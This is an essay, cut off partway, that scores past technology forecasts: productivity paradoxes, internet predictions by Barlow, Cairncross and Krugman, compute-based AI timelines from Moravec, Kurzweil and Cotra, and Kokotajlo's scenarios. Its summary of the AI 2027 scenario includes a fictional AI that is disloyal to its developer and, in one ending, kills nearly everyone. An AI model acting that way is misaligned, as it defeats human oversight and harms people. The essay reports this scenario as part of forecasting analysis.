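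After 2004, growth in the United States fell back to around 1.5% a year for the next fifteen years, even as people bought smartphones and companies moved their work online. Syverson (2022) pointed out in a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that growth had slowed in 27 of 32 rich countries.

David was careful not to promise a repeat of the 1920s boom. He called himself a cautious optimist and said that nobody could predict the future of computers from the history of the dynamo. But he expected working from home to save a lot of office space and transport once it spread. It stayed rare for another twenty years, until the COVID-19 pandemic forced companies to try it.

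### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, described how a general-purpose technology could make measured productivity too low at first and too high later. To use the technology well, companies have to retrain staff and redesign how they work. National statistics count the wages of the people doing this, but mostly don't count the resulting skills and methods as output.

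An imaginary company has 100 workers, who each make one unit of goods a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year reorganising the business around computers, and their work is worth ten units.

| Year | Workers making goods | Measured output | Output including the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reorganising | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Afterwards | 100 | 120 | 120 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 33%. If statisticians counted the reorganisation as output, productivity would stay level and then rise by 20%. Part of that 20% is a return on the earlier investment, but statisticians would miss the investment and credit the return to better technology. The gap between measured and true productivity dips and then climbs over time, roughly in the shape of a J.

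Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their method to American data and found that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software made total factor productivity 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. This correction to the level is large, but it does little to explain the slowdown. An earlier version of their paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so the correction added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth after that, and it had also added to growth before 2004.

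A J-curve can also be used to excuse wasteful spending, which would make measured productivity sag in much the same way. Anyone who uses the curve to defend a new technology therefore needs separate evidence that the hidden investment is real. David cites some evidence for computers, from studies in which firms seemed to earn suspiciously high returns on them until economists accounted for the skilled staff, training and reorganisation that came with them.

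### Barlow and the power of states

Forecasts about the internet were often political. In February 1996, the United States passed a telecommunications law that punished indecency online. John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the civil-liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, responded with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996). He complained in the accompanying email that swearing online could now cost someone $250,000. The declaration told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather," and ended by promising that people would spread across the planet "so that no one can arrest our thoughts".

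Much of this was Barlow's view of what was right, which nobody can score as a forecast. But he also accused seven countries, including China, Russia, France and the United States, of putting up barriers against the internet, and predicted that the barriers would work only for a short time.

The American barrier did fall quickly, in 1997, when the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules and one branch of the state thereby overruled the others. In France, a judge ordered Yahoo in 2000 to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo said this was technically impossible but later dropped the auctions.

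China's barriers grew much stronger. Foreign traffic enters the country through a few gateways, where equipment blocks banned sites. Chinese internet companies must delete forbidden material or risk losing their licences, and users must register under their real names. More than a billion people use this version of the internet. Barlow had assumed that people would get around such barriers if they could. Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested this by giving students in Beijing free software that bypassed the censorship. Nearly half never used it, and free access alone did not lead them to seek out politically sensitive news.

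Barlow was wrong about the direction of the internet's effect on state power in China, where it gave the government new ways to watch and steer people. In democracies, he mainly overestimated how much it would weaken the state. Encryption and file-sharing made some laws harder to enforce, but states kept most of their power because the internet runs on cables and companies within their reach. Barlow did not change his mind, according to *It's Been 20 Years Since This Man Declared Cyberspace Independence* (Greenberg, 2016). Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* gives a more mixed verdict in its title.

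### The death of distance

Frances Cairncross, a journalist at *The Economist*, made more careful forecasts in *The Death of Distance* (1997). She expected distance to stop affecting the cost of electronic communication. Companies would then place any work done on a screen wherever in the world offered the best mix of skill and price. People would spend less time in the office, and cities would become centres of culture and entertainment more than places for office work.

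She was right about the cost, since a video call to another continent now costs nothing extra. She was also right that work done on screens would move abroad. India's exports of software and related services grew from about $2 billion a year in the late 1990s to roughly $200 billion by 2024. But much of that work went to a few cities, such as Bangalore and Hyderabad. A study for the Brookings Institution found that five metropolitan areas in the United States accounted for about 90% of the growth in the country's most innovative industries between 2005 and 2017.

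Cheap communication lets a company separate its best-paid work from its factories and customers and gather that work where the most specialists live. Employers there can choose from more candidates, and workers can change jobs without moving house. Cairncross was wrong about the direction of change for these jobs but right about it for routine office work, though she overestimated how large that change would be.

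Cairncross's forecast about working from home came closer to being right after 2020. Americans did about 7% of their paid workdays at home in 2019 and have done roughly a quarter since the pandemic. Poleg, in *Krugman is wrong about the internet. Again*, argues that remote work will do to offices what e-books did to bookshops, and that most cities will suffer. But many employees still go in two or three days a week, so they can live further from the office but not on another continent. Cairncross's error was mostly in the timing, and the internet alone did not cause the change.

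### The hopes of 2011

In January and February 2011, mass protests drove out the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Protesters had used Facebook and Twitter to organise and to spread videos of police violence. Wael Ghonim, a Google employee who ran one of the main Egyptian Facebook pages, said that to liberate a society you only had to give it the internet. In a talk in 2015 he said he had been wrong.

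By then the Egyptian army had overthrown the elected president and set up a harsher government than the one the protesters had removed. Libya, Syria and Yemen had fallen into civil war. Tunisia remained a democracy until 2021, when its president suspended parliament and began ruling by decree. Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries' political rights and civil liberties, found more countries losing freedom than gaining it in every year from 2006 to 2024. The decline began before the protests, so these findings can't show that social media caused it, but they do count against the hope that the internet would spread democracy.

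Even the success in Egypt owed less to the internet than many people thought at the time. Only about a quarter of Egyptians were online, and the crowds kept growing after the government cut off nearly all access on 28 January. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci later argued that social media let movements assemble huge crowds without first building organisations that could negotiate or win elections. When Egypt voted, most of the young activists lacked an organisation like the Muslim Brotherhood's.

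Ghonim was right that social media would help people protest but wrong about where that would lead. Evgeny Morozov did better in *The Net Delusion*, published days before Tunisia's ruler fled. He argued that dictators would also use the internet, for propaganda and surveillance. As with the bomber, opponents adapted. Factory electrification did not face this problem, because a factory owner's competitors could not use electricity to slow down his machines.

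Pessimists can make the same mistake as Ghonim. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, boyd (2024) considers the claim that social media will destroy democracy just as deterministic as the claim that it will connect the world. She prefers to ask which futures a technology makes more or less likely.

### Krugman and the fax machine

Sceptical forecasts about the internet could be as wrong as enthusiastic ones. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, published in the technology magazine *Red Herring* in June 1998, Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would slow drastically, and that by about 2005 it would be clear that its effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". Snopes confirmed the source of the quotation, which people often misattribute to another magazine.

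Paul Krugman, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, underestimated how many people would use the internet. Enthusiasts cited Metcalfe's law, which says that the number of possible connections in a network grows with roughly the square of the number of users. Ten people can form 45 pairs and a hundred people can form 4,950. Krugman replied that most people have nothing to say to each other. That is true of most pairs, but a user needs only a few friends, a search engine and some shops to find the internet useful. The number of people online rose from about 190 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005. Elon University's *The Five Worst Predictions of the Internet Age* includes an earlier forecast that was also too low, at 34.9 million users by 1998.

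BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* gives Krugman no credit on usage but treats as more interesting his claim that, by 2005, the internet would prove to have affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. That claim does look less foolish when checked at the date he chose. Americans did only about 2.5% of their retail spending online in 2005, and the productivity boom had just ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected in 2000 that the stock-market value of Cisco, which makes network equipment, must exceed that of the whole fax industry. Hanson (2000), replying on the same mailing list, put Krugman's line down to "a little hyperbole". Cisco's shares then lost more than 80% of their value within three years, so their price in 2000 was poor evidence of the internet's effect on the economy. But by 2005 companies were running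 supply chains, banking and advertising over the internet, already a far bigger change than the fax machine had brought.

Krugman was wrong about the size of the internet's effect and about the direction of the wider economy. Econlib (2010) notes that he had also predicted falling productivity growth and inflation above 4%, neither of which happened. Econlib (2014) quotes him admitting that he was wrong to be sceptical about a productivity boom. The boom had already begun when his article appeared.

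## Forecasting AI from computing power

Krugman predicted that the internet's growth would soon slow down. Other forecasters have instead expected growth to continue. They pick one quantity that has grown steadily for decades, extend the curve, and use it to predict when the world will change. No other method depends so heavily on a single variable. For AI the quantity is usually computing power, but people were forecasting this way before there were computers.

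### Henry Adams and the coal supply

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the useful power the world got from coal had doubled about every ten years since 1840. Miners were digging up more coal, and engines were getting three or four times as much work out of each ton. Fisher and Severini (2025) describe in *Making AI Inevitable* how he turned this into a "Law of Acceleration" and later extended it to human thought. He predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity".

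Adams got his date from a rule that each phase of history lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. If a mechanical age began in 1600 and lasted 400 years, an electrical age would last 20 and the age after that about four and a half, so thought would reach its limit around 2025. The length of the mechanical age was uncertain, and when Adams tried 300 years instead, the date moved about a century earlier, to 1921.

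The world now mines roughly twelve times as much coal a year as it did in 1900. If the power from coal had doubled every decade from 1900 to 2025, it would have grown more than 5,000-fold. Better engines and power stations make up only a small part of the difference.

### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, predicted a technological "singularity", a point at which machines more intelligent than people would speed up progress so much that nobody could foresee what came next. He thought nobody could yet predict the technical route to it, but this didn't matter. His forecast therefore avoids Popper's objection that nobody can know a discovery before making it.

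In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His reasons were that technology keeps accelerating, that intelligent machines will design better ones, and that people will race to build them because the winner gains so much. Only the claim about acceleration is an extrapolation, and the claim about the race is close to Dafoe's argument about competition.

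Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, found a way to turn the growth of computing power into a date. In 1998 he reasoned as follows:

1. Robot-vision programs need about a billion instructions a second to detect edges and motion as well as the human retina does.
2. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions a second.
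3. If past trends continue, cheap computers will reach that speed in the 2020s.

Computing power grew more or less as forecast. In 2022 a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could do roughly 80 trillion calculations a second. But having enough hardware to run an intelligent program is different from having the program. Companies now make such programs by training them on huge amounts of data, which takes vastly more computation than running them.

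The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the boldest version of the argument. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off as it reaches its limits. But he argued that a new technology then takes over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes, and that the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth. He called this the law of accelerating returns, traced it back to the Big Bang, and extended it to the mid-2040s, when he expected human and artificial intelligence to merge.

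Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil had used, replied that the whole succession may be one large S-curve. Early data can't settle this, because an S-curve at 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential it first followed, a gap that is easy to miss in noisy measurements. At half its ceiling, it is 50% below. But assuming an S-curve is no safer, because the forecaster has to guess the ceiling. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in the early 2000s and expected use to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini point out that it has since reached about 92% in the United States.

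### Who carries the burden of argument?

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, think this is inevitable, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, think it is likely. Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's curves and relied on surveys of experts instead, but Fisher and Severini suspect that the curves had already influenced the experts. In the more recent survey, only 31% of those asked replied, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran.

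Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof. Transformationalists must show that machine intelligence is possible and that people could recognise it, that the long-term pattern of history will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Strong transformationalists must also be certain of all this. Economists whom Fisher and Severini cite found that the productivity of research has been halving about every 13 years, so steady exponential growth can depend on ever more people working to maintain it.

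This is a good argument against certainty, but it is too strict a test of the weak version. Somebody who expects human-level AI by 2040 only needs the trends in computing to continue until AI developers have enough computing power, not a law that has held since the Big Bang or growth that lasts for ever. Sceptics who expect the trends to slow before then also need a reason to think so.

Fisher and Severini add that belief in the forecast can help make it true. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to build it first, and their spending sustains the trend the forecast is based on.

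### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil wrote down far more predictions than Adams or Vinge, and gave many of them dates. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Assessing Kurzweil*, which assessed the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who rated them in random order as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. A separate group of volunteers on another website rated the statements much more harshly.

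In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. 34 people made a total of 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Predictions for | True or weakly true | Impossible to decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009, separate group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
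| 2019, 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil judged 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 correct, or 86%. Some of the gap between his score and Armstrong's comes from vague wording, since two scorers can disagree about whether a technology is "common". Some also comes from how each scorer divided up the text. Armstrong counted "Intelligent roads are in use" and the remark that local roads were still mostly conventional as two predictions, so Kurzweil could get the bold half of a sentence wrong and still score a point for the obvious half.

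The scores don't account for difficulty. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* instructed volunteers to ignore how trivial a prediction was, and used the statement that people will breathe oxygen as an example of a true one. The highest-scoring prediction for 2019 was that an underclass would still exist. But the second highest, that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically everything they did, was much less obvious in 1999.

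All the assessors agreed that five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were false. All five described people using virtual reality for ordinary contact with each other, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial touch so convincing that many people would prefer virtual sex. Kurzweil had assumed that people would want these things as soon as computers could provide them.

His defenders say he was mostly early. Some of his predictions about software, such as translation during live conversation, came true only shortly before 2019 or after it. His predictions that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely were false in 2019. A pandemic made them true in 2020, but only briefly.

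### Kurzweil's date for human-level AI

Kurzweil's best-known prediction has held up much better than the rest of the book. He told the American radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted AGI, a computer that can do anything a human can do, by 2029. Many people thought this absurd at the time. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that serious opinion in early 2026 ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Some forecasters have since moved to dates earlier than Kurzweil's.

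METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the software tasks they can complete about half the time. A task's length is the number of hours a human expert would need to do it. In November 2025 the best system managed tasks of about five hours. By February 2026 the figure was about 12 hours, although METR had so few long tasks left that the true value could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

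Kurzweil's prediction has three years to go and a good chance of coming true, but his reasoning has held up less well than his date. He put the brain's power at 20 million billion calculations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2019. A graphics card at roughly that price in 2019 did about 13 trillion, less than a thousandth as many. AI developers made up the difference by buying tens of thousands of much more expensive chips and running them together. His forecast didn't account for how much money people would spend.

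### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, included spending in her draft report of 2020, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. She explained on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, that by "transformative" she meant AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, lays out her method, which goes roughly like this:

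1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network of similar power with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that requirement year by year, because better algorithms will train the same network with less computation.
4. Estimate how much computation the richest AI project could buy each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
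5. Find the year in which the project can afford the training run.

The hardest step is using the brain's computing speed to estimate how much computation it takes to train an AI. Cotra didn't trust any single answer, so she weighted several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Training takes about as much computation as | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
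| Short horizon | A brain-sized network needs to learn from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same, with examples lasting up to several days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with examples lasting weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network needs if it has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All animal brains have performed since brains evolved | 10% |

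She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that none of these would be enough.

The lifetime anchor needs one multiplication. A brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ in all, only about three times what OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 in 2020. (Cotra then raised this anchor's requirement, because artificial networks learn less efficiently than children.) For the three horizon anchors, the calculation is

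training computation = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples.

Suppose a network does 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 20 trillion examples. If it can learn from examples one second long, training takes 2 × 10²⁹ operations. If it has to work for 17 minutes before its performance can be scored, training takes about a thousand times as many.

Combining the anchors gave Cotra a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by about 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

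### Three growth rates multiplied

Cotra's model combines the growth of money, hardware and ideas in one quantity, called effective compute:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a given amount of computation achieves. Adams had measured coal similarly, by multiplying the tons by the work that engines got from each ton. Because the three factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too, and a modest error in one rate compounds over the years.

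Alexander compared the model's assumptions with measurements by the research group Epoch AI, drawing on a 2025 report card by John Crox. He found that Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computation, which is impressive, since in 2020 few people expected companies to build data centres on the scale they have. On algorithms she had assumed improvement of about 30% a year, and the measured rate was about 200%, a yearly tripling. Over five years, this makes an enormous difference:

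1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 3.7

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

At 30% a year, algorithms would have needed about 21 years to improve as much as they did in five.

Alexander puts the total growth in effective compute at 10.7 times a year, while the forecasters had expected 3.6. *Takeoff speeds update*, which reworks a later version of Cotra's model with Epoch's data, puts the measured figure at about 12 and the assumed one at 2.5. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve factors of ten, which would take about 11 or 12 years to cover at the measured rates and about 22 or 30 years at the assumed ones.

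| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to grow a trillionfold | Arrival, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (assumed) | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6 times (assumed) | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times (measured) | 12 | 2032 |
| 12 times (measured) | 11 | 2031 |

This simple division leaves out most of Cotra's model, but it gives dates close to the published ones. It also suggests that Alexander is a little generous about the hardware side. If algorithms accounted for 30% of the assumed growth of 2.5 times a year, the forecast had physical computation growing about 1.9 times a year, while Epoch measured growth of 4 to 5 times a year. The figures differ partly because companies ran each training job for longer, which the forecasters had left out.

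### Where the 30% came from

Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed that the requirement for transformative AI would halve more slowly, about every two and a half years, because she thought researchers could not practise on it directly as they could on a standard image test.

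That adjustment explains only part of the error. Without it, the forecast would have been that algorithms improve about 13-fold in five years instead of 3.7-fold, still far short of 243-fold. The bigger problem was that the evidence came from image recognition, where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements. Large language models were new, so there was much more left to find.

Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly a tripling or quadrupling each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the computation needed to match an older model's abilities falls far faster than that. A commenter objected that the result depended on a few older models whose developers had used computation wastefully. Effective compute is a useful measure,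 but algorithmic progress, its least certain factor, turned out to matter most.

Some critics nearly spotted this. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that an apparently complicated model depended on one or two inputs. He thought the important one was Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that she had made the forecast overconfident by giving important growth rates single values instead of ranges. Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks this has not happened, but Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner.

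A less flattering explanation for the late date is that forecasters know roughly what answer will sound sensible when they choose a model's inputs. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithms, she might have raised the training requirement to compensate. Nobody can test this, but at least one reader put his own values into her spreadsheet at the time and got a median of about 2030, which shows that the model's structure allowed dates twenty years apart.

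### Cotra's revisions

Cotra began revising her dates long before the retrospective. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she moved her median for transformative AI to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance that it would arrive by 2030. Her main reason, which had little to do with computing power, was that she had come to think AI could transform the world without first automating all of science, because automating AI research would quickly produce the rest. In the 2023 debate *AI Timelines*, she gave a median of 13 years until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely.

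In January 2026, after moving to METR, she forecast that AI systems would manage software tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. A month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that this already looked much too low, and guessed more than 100 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would be doing all AI research without humans by the end of the year.

Cotra underestimated the pace of AI progress, and did so again in January 2026, whereas sceptics usually accuse AI-centric forecasters of expecting too much too soon. For a funder who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, a forecast that is too late is more dangerous than one that is too early. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy and its allies of letting badly founded late dates control funding. Cotra's report did give a 10% chance by 2031, but a funder who looked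 only at the median would have missed that.

Cotra's choice to forecast from computing power has held up well. Since 2020 AI has improved largely because companies trained it with more computation and used that computation more efficiently, as she expected. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still expressed a milestone in effective compute in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the judgment that Cotra's forecast was about twenty years too late is based on newer forecasts. Her anchors are also untested, since nobody yet knows how much computation transformative AI requires.

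Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, but her model forecast only the year in which somebody could afford to train a capable enough system. Companies would then have to build and use it, and she did not try to model events that might stop them. A reader of her 2022 update pointed out that governments can easily control the production of advanced chips, because the chips come from a few factories that cost billions of dollars each. If governments limited production, the date could be decades later, even if every growth rate in the model had been correct until then.

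## Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo: What 2026 Looks Like and AI 2027

Cotra's model gave a year in which somebody could afford to train transformative AI, but she did not try to describe what people would do before or after that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, has tried to do so in two scenarios. He wrote the first alone in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, and the second with four co-writers in 2025. Both scenarios cover technology and society, so readers can compare his accuracy on the two subjects.

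### Writing the future a year at a time

In August 2021 Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI safety. He wanted to write the most realistic detailed history of the future he could. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if everything in that account had happened, and continued this way to 2026. ChatGPT was fifteen months away, and few people outside the field had used a language model.

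Writing in this order makes each year's events conditional on the earlier ones, which avoids one of the mistakes people make when they multiply the probabilities of steps. But an early error carries over into every later year, and the result is still only one of many possible paths. Kokotajlo presented it as one way things might turn out, and didn't assign probabilities to most events.

In early 2025 a LessWrong contributor picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

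| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All predictions | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The last column here adds up the three years. The evaluator's own totals are 19 correct, 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, which add up to only 33. On either count, more than half of Kokotajlo's predictions were completely right. That share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on the last.

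The evaluator gave two points for a correct prediction and one for a near miss, the same scale Arb Research had used for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 by the evaluator's count, or 1.34 when calculated from the yearly figures, compared with 0.82 for Asimov. The comparison is biased in Kokotajlo's favor because he predicted at most a little over three years ahead, while Asimov predicted an average of 36 years ahead.

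The evaluator also spent only about an hour on the grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. Some of the predictions were easy, such as "The hype is building" for 2022. But the evaluator judged that every prediction that failed outright was a risky one that went beyond what experts already agreed on.

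### Better on technology than on society

Narayanan and Kapoor, who have debated Kokotajlo's team in public, write that the 2021 scenario's technical predictions were accurate, that its social ones mostly were not, and that Kokotajlo has conceded this. The evaluator had a similar impression after skimming the results, but did not sort the 35 predictions into technical and social ones. These are some of the scenario's more specific forecasts, including a few that the evaluator did not grade.

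| Forecast | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems reason in written steps before answering | Capability | Correct |
| The largest training run by 2024 uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Capability | Roughly correct |
| AI matches experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | Capability | Three years too late |
| By 2023, AI models earn back their training costs within a year or so | Effect | Judged correct |
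| Governments impose sweeping export controls on AI chips | Effect | Correct, from October 2022 |
| In 2024 the hype fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Effect | Judged wrong |
| In 2024 new factories begin to end the chip shortage | Effect | Judged wrong |
| Kamala Harris wins the 2024 election | Effect | Wrong |
| AI-driven persuasion splits the internet into hostile ideological camps | Effect | Mostly wrong |

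Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the general pattern. Kokotajlo's errors on capability also tended to be underestimates of how fast AI would improve. Some of the verdicts on his predictions about effects are debatable. For example, one reader thought the prediction that hype would fade was "completely on the money", although ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 300 million a year later.

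The two forecasts about AI's effects that came true followed closely from the technology's value. People will pay for a product if it is useful enough, and a government that fears a rival will try to stop the rival from getting the components. The forecasts that failed depended on what voters, readers and chip manufacturers would do. Kokotajlo expected AI to make persuasion more powerful by making messages cheaper to produce, but people already see far more political messages than they act on, so cheaper messages do not necessarily change more minds.

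Kokotajlo conceded particular errors, but the evidence that he conceded his social predictions had mostly failed is weaker. In reply to the evaluation, he said that one of his odder social predictions, involving Mormons, "totally didn't happen". He also accepted that the mix of people still on Twitter might count against the splintering he had forecast. But he half-jokingly suggested that Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and Donald Trump's creation of Truth Social kept things "basically on track". When a reader asked what he would change about the rest of the scenario, he mainly said that he would put less emphasis on video games.

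### From automated coding to a superpower crisis

The second scenario is far more ambitious. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onwards. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played out the roles of companies and governments, and took comments from more than a hundred readers. They wrote it period by period until they reached an ending, threw that version away and started again. The story runs roughly as follows:

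1. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can write code, because coding is a large part of AI research and a company that automates its own research will pull ahead of its rivals.
2. By early 2026 its AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster. By January 2027 a model called Agent-2 triples it.
3. In February 2027 China steals Agent-2. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, and both countries move military forces near Taiwan.
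4. In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, meaning that it does the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply.
5. AI then takes over the rest of AI research, including the choice of what to investigate. By the end of 2027 it is better than any human at every mental task.
6. OpenBrain finds signs that its AI is not loyal to it and has to decide whether to stop. In one ending it races on for fear of China, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down and regains control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

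The key quantity in this chain is the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company with AI makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so a multiplier of 2 does not double the overall pace.

A large multiplier can turn years of research into months. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the supplements that explain the reasoning, estimates that human researchers working alone would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. (Its 80% range runs from 1.5 to 10 years, and it also allows a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be good enough.) With a multiplier of 5, four years of research takes

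4 years ÷ 5 ≈ 10 months,

and less if the multiplier rises along the way.

AI 2027 takes bottlenecks into account. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which the team counts as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. This labour makes algorithmic progress only four times faster, because the company still has to wait for experiments and its AI is not yet good at deciding which ones to run. A sceptic can still object that four is too high, or that the bottlenecks outside the laboratory are worse. The political steps also need separate evidence or argument. A government could respond to a stolen model by nationalising the company or negotiating a treaty, and the model's abilities don't determine which it will choose. The team accepted part of this by writing two endings that diverge because people make different decisions.

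### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title "AI 2027" to mean that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, but that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

Both can be true because a forecast of a date usually has a long tail of late outcomes. Suppose someone gives 20% to 2027, 17% to 2028, 14% to 2029, and spreads the other 49% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. A story built from the most likely next event at each step also tends to run early, because delays can be much longer than usual but not much shorter. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that people treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario",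 meaning one faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities.

This makes scoring harder, because if events run later than the scenario, they match what its writers thought was more likely than not. The writers' individual forecasts are a fairer test of their beliefs about timing, while the scenario is a better test of whether they understood how one development would lead to another.

### How the team graded its first year

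*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published in February 2026, compared the scenario with events. It converted each numerical prediction into a pace of progress, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, for example, AI companies reached valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, which gives a pace of about one-third.

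| Measure | Scenario | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered less informative than what AI could do with it. They therefore grouped the predictions by subject and combined the groups, which gave a pace of between 58% and 66%, reported as about 65%. Taking the fifteen predictions separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, so the team chose the method less favorable to its forecast. By July 2026 they had more data, and a preliminary analysis raised the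 overall figure to about 75%.

A simple calculation turns the pace into dates. In the scenario, the period of very rapid progress begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. At 65% of the speed, it would begin after

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

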